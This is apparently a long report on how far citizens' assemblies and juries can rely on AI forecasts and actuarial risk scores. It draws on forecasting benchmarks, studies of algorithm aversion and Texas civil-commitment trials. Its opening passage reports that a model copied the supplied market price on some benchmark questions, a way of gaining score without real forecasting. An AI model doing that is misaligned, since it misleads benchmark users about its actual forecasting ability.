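The objection that matters most to a lay body is that models can copy the market's price on market questions, which is a sensible way to get a good score but doesn't show whether they can forecast. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the Institute itself found that GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

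Dominus calculates that anyone who submitted the supplied price every time would score 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. Somebody who looked up the latest price on the due date and copied that would get 72.3. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6, so copying alone doesn't explain the best scores. (The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.)

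Copying the market price could explain many of the other results. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without that price. They score 68.1 when given the price, which is worse than if they had repeated it, and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

The Financial Times found a similar dependence when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to *Not So Fast*, the system only matched the market, and its explanation of one forecast said that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that its own forecasters have beaten the market on these decisions.

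No market sets a price on whether a particular man will reoffend or how many households in one city would accept a grant. A body with such a question should give little weight to a system's score on market questions unless the system also forecasts well without a market price. Results on dataset questions are some evidence of whether it does, and machines look strong on those questions. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary table. But dataset questions come with long series of past values, which an assembly considering a new policy may not have.

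### The questions public bodies ask

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months, whereas an assembly on climate policy wants to know about 2040 or 2050. ForecastBench includes questions about periods of up to ten years, but most of its long-range questions are still open.

Accuracy also depends on the question's subject and wording. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and made them worse in others, where the models overweighted rumours and recent events or lost track of the question's definitions. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that AI forecasters' main strategic errors were misjudging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would carry out their stated plans. This weakness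 is serious if an assembly asks what will happen once a government has promised to act on the assembly's recommendations.

Human crowds have uneven records too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on such forecasts may have the same biases.

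A model's answers to related questions may also contradict each other. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that more than a third of households will install a heat pump, and a 50% chance that a third or fewer will. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Anyone who could sell the model a £1 bet on each, at 60p and 50p, would collect £1.10 and pay out £1, for a certain profit of 10p. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the incoherence of models' stock-return forecasts by the largest profit such bets could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could make ten times worse. An assembly can run a crude version of this test by asking for the probability that a policy will meet its target and, in a separate session, the probability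 that it will not.

### If we do this, what will happen?

Assemblies mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how many households would install heat pumps if the government offered a grant. Alexander spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. He reports that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. The Institute was preparing a new test.

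Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the assembly's question. Suppose gas prices are equally likely to be high or low next year. If they are high, 40% of households will install a heat pump with a grant and 30% without one. If they are low, the figures are 20% and 10%. The grant therefore adds 10 percentage points either way. But suppose the government is more likely to offer a grant when gas is expensive: 80% likely if prices are high and 20% likely if they are low. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

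With a grant: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

Without a grant: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

An assembly that subtracts one forecast from the other will conclude that the grant adds 22 points, more than twice its real effect. This is because a grant is a sign that gas is probably expensive, and expensive gas raises heat pump sales even without a grant.

The assembly needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without the grant, holding fixed everything that influenced the decision to offer it. It could ask for forecasts with and without the grant at high gas prices, then at low gas prices, and compare only those that assume the same price. Alexander describes a larger version of this method. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. He knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study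 of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters, as it would here if nobody thought of gas prices.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because in real life nobody can go back and, for example, withhold a grant to see what happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) addresses this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. The forecaster reads a report on the state of a game and answers questions about what comes next. The researchers can then run the game twice from the same point, changing one thing the second time, and measure the difference it makes.

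Games are easier to predict than countries. Alexander defends the method by arguing that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might still be similar in both. If AI systems confuse correlation with cause even in Freeciv, an assembly would have good reason to distrust their causal forecasts about heat pumps. Success in the game would be weaker evidence for trusting those forecasts, because the report the forecaster reads describes a world with known rules.

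### One miss and a run of misses

Some questions have no useful precedent, and questions about AI progress may be among them. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

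A single event that happens after being given a 5% chance does not refute the forecaster, since a calibrated forecaster's 5% events should happen about one time in twenty. But suppose a forecaster gave 5% to each of ten unrelated events and three of them happened. If 5% was right each time, three or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so the forecasts were much more likely too low.

The calculation needs all ten forecasts, including the seven for which the event did not happen, which a critic who lists only the three misses leaves out. The events must also be unrelated, but one unexpected advance can make many forecasts about AI wrong at once. Alexander notes that some experts doubt there is a problem at all. But errors in the same direction year after year are hard to attribute to a single surprise. An assembly on AI policy should probably treat such forecasts as more likely to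 be too slow than too fast.

### Hurricanes and reoffending

Under the right conditions, a machine forecaster can build a good record, as Google DeepMind's hurricane model has. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

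Forecasters learn within days where a hurricane went, and they can check many forecasts of the same few quantities against each storm. Their forecasts also don't affect the storm's path. A lay body planning an evacuation can therefore rely heavily on a hurricane model without understanding it, though the model's track record covers the storm's path and strength, not how many residents will leave when told to.

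Actuarial risk scores are much less accurate. A common measure of how well they rank people by risk is the chance that a randomly chosen man who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50% and perfect ranking 100%. *Static-99R* (Helmus, Kelley and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on the score of that name, reports a figure of about 69%. Many men who never reoffend therefore score higher than many who do.

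The published five-year rate of known reoffending for men with a score of 6 is 17.6%, so a juror who took that score as a prediction that a man would reoffend would be wrong more than four times out of five. The juror could still use the rate itself if it is right for men like the man in question.

Checking whether that rate is right takes years, and the records miss unreported offences. Unlike a hurricane forecast, the forecast can also affect the outcome. If the jury confines the man because of his score, he cannot reoffend in the community, and nobody learns what he would have done. The evidence therefore comes from men who went free, and they may differ from the men whom juries confine in ways that the score does not record.

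## Do people give machine advice too little weight or too much?

When people get advice from a machine that is more accurate than they are, they usually end up less accurate than if they had simply followed it. In that sense they give the advice too little weight, even in experiments where they give it more weight than the same advice from another person. They are also poor at spotting when a generally good machine is wrong, and trusting it more would not fix that. Almost all the evidence comes from people who worked alone, online or in a laboratory, with at most a few dollars at stake, so applying it to juries and assemblies requires some caution.

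### First estimate, advice, final estimate

In the usual experiment, participants make an estimate, receive advice and then make a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice from these three numbers.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the man's real weight. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and ended at 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. The participant's error would have fallen from 21 pounds to 12, while adopting the advice outright would have cut it to 1.

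The measure can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who moves from 162 to 166 gets a weight of 4. Researchers therefore usually count anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0, and some drop cases in which the first estimate was close to the advice.

An average weight can also hide large differences between people. If five jurors adopt a forecast and seven ignore it, their average weight is about 0.42, nearly the same as if all twelve had moved two-fifths of the way toward it.

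Other experiments ask participants to choose whether their own forecasts or a machine's will determine their pay. This shows which forecaster people prefer to rely on, but not whether they would have moved their own forecasts partway toward the machine's. Some of the disagreement between studies comes from this difference in method.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

The best-known evidence of aversion uses the betting method. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. Others saw only the model's results or only their own, and a control group skipped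 the practice. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on themselves for ten forecasts, earning a dollar for each one that was close enough.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast better than they did. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

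Dietvorst and colleagues ran five such studies with about 2,400 participants in all. In two of them, which used a different task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both the human's and the model's results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

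The aversion here is a reaction to seeing the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were indifferent. A lawyer who spends an hour on a risk score's errors could therefore turn a jury against it, even if the jurors would make more errors on their own, because nobody has counted the jurors' errors.

### The same advice under two labels

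Logg and colleagues studied how people treat a machine's advice before they have seen the machine fail. They gave participants identical advice and changed only its stated source. In each of these experiments, people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

| Task | Participants in the experiment | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
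| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one person will find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with students and paid volunteers | 154 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them specialists in judgment and decision-making. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite of the actual result.

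Expertise made people less receptive to advice. In another experiment, 70 American national security professionals and 301 lay people forecast events such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. The professionals heavily discounted advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the lay people were more accurate than the professionals, which is mildly encouraging for lay decision bodies.

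These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because the participants had no record of the algorithm's errors and mostly compared it with strangers. When Logg and colleagues used the betting method, 88% of participants chose a model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Much of the apparent distrust of machines may therefore be people's overconfidence in their own judgment.

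A juror, however, more often has to weigh a score against a psychologist's opinion than against a random stranger's guess. The difference in the weight people give to advice labelled as human or machine may shrink or reverse when the human is an expert.

### Why uncertainty makes people prefer themselves

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. People chose their own forecasts more often when the researchers made the outcome less predictable. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this held even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

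Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to what they call diminishing sensitivity to error. To most people, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. Suppose an adviser to a citizens' assembly is exactly right half the time and 12 points out the other half, while a simulation is always 5 points out. The adviser's average error is 6 and the simulation's is 5. But if an error feels only as bad as its square root, the adviser's errors feel like 0 and 3.5, an average of about 1.7, while the simulation's feel like 2.2. The assembly will then prefer the adviser, despite the larger average error.

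People who want a chance of being exactly right may be especially reluctant to rely on probabilities. A 15% forecast that a man will reoffend can never match the outcome exactly, because he either reoffends or doesn't. If 15% is the true rate, a juror who always predicts that such men won't reoffend is exactly right 85% of the time. Jurors may therefore prefer the flat prediction, even though it has a worse Brier score than the 15% forecast (0.15 against 0.1275, where lower is better).

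A related mistake is to hold the machine to a standard that nobody applies to the alternative. Chicago Booth describes a study in which people were told that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal. They kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it forecasts better than they do. A court may have good reasons to set a minimum standard for evidence. But jurors who reject a score because it isn't right often enough must still decide, and what they use instead may be right less often.

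### One man or a whole policy

By 2025 researchers had run enough experiments to pool them in meta-analyses. These measure preference by a standardised difference, d, which is people's average response to a machine minus their average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive d means people prefer the machine.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they both saw it as more capable than humans and saw personal treatment as unnecessary. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time when d is 0.27, and about 36% of the time when d is −0.50.

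*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a smaller average aversion, d = −0.21, in 440 results from 76,142 consumers. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance, in 287 results from more than 119,000 people. An experiment from 2015 is therefore a poor guide to how much people dislike machine advice in 2026, though it may still be a good guide to how they react when they see that advice fail.

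The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below exclude eight outliers. The last column gives the range in which the true preference should fall in 80% of new settings.

| How people see the task | Average preference for AI (d) | Range for new settings |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |
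| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |

A citizens' assembly that wants to know how many households would accept a grant needs little personal treatment. Its attitude should then depend mostly on whether members think the simulation is better than people at such questions, a belief that moves the average from −0.47 to 0.27. Good evidence of accuracy could therefore persuade an assembly to trust the simulation.

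If jurors in a commitment trial think the man before them deserves to be judged as an individual, the table suggests they would be averse to the score whether or not they believe it is accurate, so more evidence of its accuracy may not change their attitude. Zehnle and colleagues also found that responses were more negative in public safety than in areas such as business.

This is only a rough guide to real juries. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, attributes the preference for personal treatment to people's desire to see *themselves* as unique. His examples are patients and job applicants. Jurors judge someone else and may care less about that person's uniqueness than the person does. The two large meta-analyses also contradict each other on robots, which drew the most negative responses in one and greater appreciation in the other, so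 it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single moderator.

The wish for individual treatment is not always a bias, either. The bedridden man in the earlier example differed from others with his score in a way the score could not record.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Letting people change a forecast slightly is one of the most effective known ways to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test. They told participants truthfully that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

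The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people used the model. In a later study with 816 people, 47% used the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% used it. Most people did not use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 by 1.3.

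Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model. But in a study of airline traffic, participants who could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than those who could not change the forecasts, even though they used the model as willingly as those who could make only small adjustments. Limiting the size of each change therefore seems safer than limiting the number of changes.

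A strict limit on adjusting the forecast can stop people from using information the model lacks. These studies were not designed to show that drawback, because their participants had no such information. Jurors who learn that a man is bedridden may have good reason to lower a 15% forecast to about 2%, but a 5-point limit would stop them. A lay body could treat small adjustments as routine and require a stated reason for large ones, such as a fact the forecast leaves out, though nobody appears to have tested that rule on a jury.

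Researchers have tried many other remedies. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found that the remedies reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Changes to the setting where people meet the algorithm reduced it most, by 0.55 standard deviations. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

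Reducing aversion in these ways is risky for a lay body, because it improves decisions only if the forecast deserves more weight than it was getting. A jury would presumably also trust a bad score more after hearing that many others had found it useful, and their approval is weak evidence if they could not audit the score either.

### When is a weight wrong?

To show that people gave a machine the wrong weight, a researcher needs a benchmark, such as the ideal weight that follows from the size and correlation of the two sides' errors. Aversion or appreciation alone doesn't show this. In the photograph experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30, but both weights would be too low if the ideal weight were 0.8 and too high if it were 0.2.

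Logg and colleagues ran such a test with 671 people. Some received one person's guess, drawn at random from those of 314 earlier participants, and others received the output of an algorithm based on all 314 guesses. Two equally good guesses deserve equal weight, so the ideal weight for one person's advice is 0.5. An average of 314 guesses deserves almost all the weight, because the participant's own guess is only one of 315 and there is no reason to think it is better than the others.

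Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which counts as algorithm appreciation by the usual definition. But these weights were below the ideal by 0.26 for the person and by about 0.66 for the algorithm, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice far more.

People can give machine advice the right weight on average and still decide badly if they rely on it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. People fall short of that standard partly because they rely on the machine too often or too seldom, and partly because they fail to tell when its advice is better than their own view.

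Suppose a person and a machine disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases. In 80 of them, the machine is right 80% of the time. The other 20 involve a serious illness that the machine does not record, and there it is right only 20% of the time. The best policy is to follow the machine in the 80 and overrule it in the 20, which gives 80 right answers:

80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.8 = 80

Someone who follows the machine every time over-relies on it and gets 68 right (64 + 4). Someone who follows it in 80 cases picked at random relies on it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but gets only about 61 right. In an experiment that measured only the amount of reliance, the second person would get a perfect score despite getting fewer cases right than the first.

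### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people rely on machines in the right cases. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

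The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Where the people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time in two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
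| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when the machine is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. On the hotel reviews, people got most of the benefit of the machine's advice but lost some of it by overruling the machine when it was right. A jury that cannot predict reoffending much better than chance would probably make the same mistake, unless it has real information that the score lacks.

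Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too gloomy. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (0.12). They tended to do worse elsewhere (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

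None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and others, who argue that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. Calling such participants irrational would be unfair.

This defence of human judgment offers little reassurance about juries. Jurors decide one case and don't learn during the trial whether the score was right. They resemble participants in the experiments without feedback, including those in which explanations were associated with worse results.

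Feedback helps here, but it drove people away from a good model in the 2015 experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2015 participants had to choose between the model and a human before they saw the cases that would determine their pay. In most of the studies that Berger and colleagues examined, people made each decision after receiving the AI's advice on that case, so they could make some use of what they learned about where the machine fails.

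### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments used statistical models or older AI systems, and a language model that talks and gives reasons might affect people differently. So far, the overall result is much the same. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for most of the searching and reading. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. They again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35, although only 171 results allow that comparison. Results were better when the human and machine divided the task, but this may reflect the kinds of task that can be divided.

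*AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more when the AI explained its advice, which the 2024 meta-analysis did not find. But the gain is measured against people working alone, so it does not show that explanations help people recognise bad advice.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI assistant is by talking to it over several turns. In its first three experiments, people adjusted to the assistant's reliability when they learned the true answers, but not otherwise. A lay body that questions an AI forecaster at length may therefore form a strong impression of its reliability with little basis.

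*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment that compared AI advice with a human expert's, which most of the label experiments did not do. The average weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These are close enough to suggest neither strong aversion to AI advice nor strong appreciation of it. A different calculation from the same experiment gives 0.55 for the expert, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between studies.

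### Do people use the adviser they say they prefer?

People may prefer a machine's advice without letting it change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person before deciding how much to give. They preferred the model's advice, but those who received it donated no differently from those advised by a person or given no advice. Only 64% of the participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the donation result was the same when the researchers excluded the doubters.

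The result might not carry over to forecasts, because how much to give to charity is partly a question of values, on which people may reasonably ignore any adviser. But the forecasting experiments found a similar pattern. In the 2015 studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants could recognise that an algorithm was better on average and still choose their own judgement. Qin and colleagues found, across all the studies they collected, that appreciation of algorithms was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.

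A lawyer who asks potential jurors whether they trust algorithms will therefore learn little about how much a score will influence them. The lawyer would learn more by asking them for an estimate before they see the score and another afterwards.

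## What have juries done with risk scores and other machine evidence?

Civil commitment trials are the closest real case of lay people weighing a computed forecast. By 2014, twenty American states and the federal government had laws that let them commit some sexual offenders indefinitely after their sentences ended, and a jury usually makes the decision. *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, 2014) explains that the state must generally prove that the man has a history of sexual offending and a mental abnormality, that he has difficulty controlling his behaviour, and that he is likely to offend again. His record normally settles the question of his history, and an expert usually presents a risk score on whether he is likely to reoffend.

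In the Texas trials described below, the experts used the Static-99, which differs from its successor, the Static-99R, only in the points it gives for age at release. To build the score, researchers took groups of men who had left prison and recorded which of them the authorities later caught committing another sexual offence. They gave points for facts in the men's old records that were associated with reoffending, such as age and earlier offences, and calculated the reoffending rate for each total.

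### Twenty-six trials in Texas

According to the forensic psychologist Karen Franklin's *Texas SVP jurors ignoring actuarial risk scores* (2013), Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 299 jurors at the end of 26 such trials. Twenty-five of the juries voted to commit the man. The other jury could not agree, and that man lost his retrial. Since the verdicts hardly varied, the researchers compared the scores with the jurors' ratings of how likely each man was to commit a new sexual offence within a year of release. They found no sign that jurors who heard higher scores gave higher ratings.

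This study is the best-known evidence that real juries ignore risk scores, but its 299 jurors judged only 26 men. If each trial counts as one case, the correlation between score and average rating would have to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Most jurors also thought the man they were judging was likely to reoffend within the year, which left little room for a high score to raise their ratings.

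The cases were also not randomly selected. Officials and prosecutors use the scores when deciding whom to bring to trial, so a man with a low score probably goes to trial only if something else in his file worries them. Jurors who consider him as dangerous as a man with a high score may be reacting, perhaps rightly, to that other information.

Jurors gave lower risk ratings in trials where the defence called an expert. Only seven of the 26 trials had a defence expert, while almost all had two experts for the state. The men with defence experts may have been less dangerous, because defence lawyers often struggle to find an expert willing to testify for a man who is plainly dangerous. The lower ratings therefore don't establish that a second opinion makes jurors more sceptical.

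Turner, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) asked 462 jurors from 40 trials what had influenced them (*Jurors report that risk measure scores matter in sexually violent predator trials*). The jurors said the risk scores mattered, but less than the man's sexual offending history, his failure to change and his lack of remorse. People don't always know what influenced them, but if these jurors were right, some of them counted earlier offences twice, because the score already includes them.

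### Is a 1% chance "likely"?

Texas law does not define "likely" as a specific probability. Knighton and colleagues surveyed 153 jurors from 14 trials that had just ended in commitment. They asked whether the jurors would call a man likely to commit a new sex crime if the chance was 1%, then 15%, then higher chances up to 75%. If a juror thinks any "likely" reoffender should be committed, the lowest chance the juror calls likely is a decision threshold. The formula for that threshold then shows how much worse the juror must think it is to release a man who reoffends than to confine one who would not.

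| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called it "likely" | How many times worse a miss must be than needless confinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% | 99 |
| 15% | 81.7% | 5.7 |
| 25% | 97.4% | 3 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |

A ratio of 5.7 or 3 is easy to defend when the missed case is a rape, but a ratio of 99 is much harder to defend. Of the sexual offenders whom Texas released from prison, 3.2% faced a new sexual charge within about five years. If a jury knew only that rate and confined anyone whose risk was at least 1%, it would confine all of these men, although only 32 in every 1,000 would go on to face such a charge. The true number of reoffenders is higher, because many victims never report the crime, but it would have to be far higher for most of those confinements to be necessary.

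A juror with a threshold that low could believe the expert's figures and still vote to commit every man, whatever his score. Depending on the score and the period the expert chose, the jurors in these trials could have heard rates from about 5% to 52%, all well above 1%.

Every juror in the Texas sample set the bar for "likely" at 50% or lower, which breaks no rule in Texas. The highest court in Massachusetts has forbidden attaching a number to the word, but Iowa defines it as more likely than not. The survey doesn't show whether an Iowa judge's instructions would be enough to raise the bar jurors set.

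The 53.6% figure may be too high. The questions always began with 1%, which may have drawn some jurors towards a low answer. The jurors had also just declared a man likely to reoffend, and may not have wanted to cast doubt on their verdict. It is also unclear what they thought commitment involved. Texas at the time treated the men it committed as outpatients but kept this from juries, so a juror who pictured a locked hospital could have meant something quite different by the same threshold than one who pictured supervision at home.

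### Ignoring the forecast or weighing the harm?

Jurors who commit a man with a low risk score may have ignored the forecast, which is a mistake about the facts. Or they may have accepted it and decided that even a small risk of rape is too much, which is a value judgment that Texas law leaves to them. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which happened.

The ratings in the 2013 survey suggest neglect, since the harm a crime would do doesn't affect how probable it is. But Knighton and colleagues point out that people tend to read words such as "likely" as meaning a higher probability when the outcome is severe. A juror who calls a man "likely" to reoffend may therefore be partly expressing how bad it would be if he did.

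A third possibility is that jurors first decide to commit the person and then adjust their standard to fit. Of the jurors who had heard a relatively low score, 74.4% called a 1% chance likely, compared with 31.4% of those who had heard a high one. A juror with a settled view of how much harm each kind of mistake would do would give the same answer whatever the score. Knighton and colleagues take the difference as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to support the conclusion they want.

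Their explanation is plausible, but the low-score group had 43 jurors from just four trials, and the high-score group had 35 from three. One or two unusual juries could account for much of the gap. If prosecutors had picked the low-scoring men because their crimes were especially cruel, the jurors would also have had a good reason to accept a lower threshold. Either of the more interesting explanations would mean that the jurors had noticed the score.

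To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to randomly give jurors either a high or a low score for the same man. Before revealing the score, they would ask each juror for the percentage chance that the man will reoffend within a stated period, and how many men the juror would confine needlessly to prevent one rape. They would ask for the percentage again afterwards. If jurors neglect the forecast, their percentages will not change. If they are making a value judgment, their percentages will change, but their verdict will change only when the forecast crosses the threshold implied by their earlier answer. If they reason backwards from the verdict, they will change their threshold after hearing the score.

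*‘He seems odd’* (2021) carried out the first part of this test with 427 mock jurors, who read about a man in prison for rape. Some read that he was a former bank manager who played the organ at church, and others that he was a janitor whom a neighbour called odd. None of these details predicts reoffending, but the first group put his risk at 40.9% and the second at 55.1%. Everyone then read his Static-99R result, which gave a five-year reoffending rate of 7.0% to 8.8%. The average estimate fell to 25.6%, and the gap between the groups shrank to under five points and was no longer statistically significant.

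The score moved the jurors' average estimate from about 48% to 25.6%, which is 0.56 of the way to the middle of the published range. That is more weight than people gave the algorithm's advice in the photograph and song experiments, but probably still too little, since the jurors had no special knowledge of the man. Part of the remaining gap may be reasonable, because the rate covered known offences within five years and the jurors apparently gave an estimate with no time limit. The average also hides a split, since 100 of the 427 jurors gave final estimates so far above the median that the study's own rule would have excluded them as outliers.

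Jurors' estimates of risk can change without changing their decisions. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes an experiment in which Batastini and colleagues gave 155 former jurors an expert's assessment of a violent offender in several formats. Those who heard only "medium risk" greatly overestimated his risk, while those who heard a percentage largely followed it. Yet the groups did not differ in the sentence they chose or in their willingness to release him. This would make sense if jurors accepted the number but decided mostly on other grounds, such as the seriousness of the crime. The experiment does not show whether they carefully weighed the consequences or simply acted out of anger.

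### Scores against clinical opinion

Psychologists can also judge a man's risk without a formula, from interviews and experience. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, cite a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which such unstructured judgment predicted reoffending substantially worse than actuarial scores did. Jurors may still prefer it. In a 2012 experiment, Krauss and colleagues showed people from a jury pool a filmed hearing, and clinical testimony influenced them more than actuarial testimony. But *‘He seems odd’* points out that the actuarial expert in that film said he had used two instruments and never gave their results, so the jurors had no actuarial result to compare with the clinical opinion.

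Real jurors do not seem to think poorly of actuarial instruments. *‘He seems odd’* cites a survey in which jurors in these trials said experts who used the instruments were more accurate than those who relied on clinical judgment alone.

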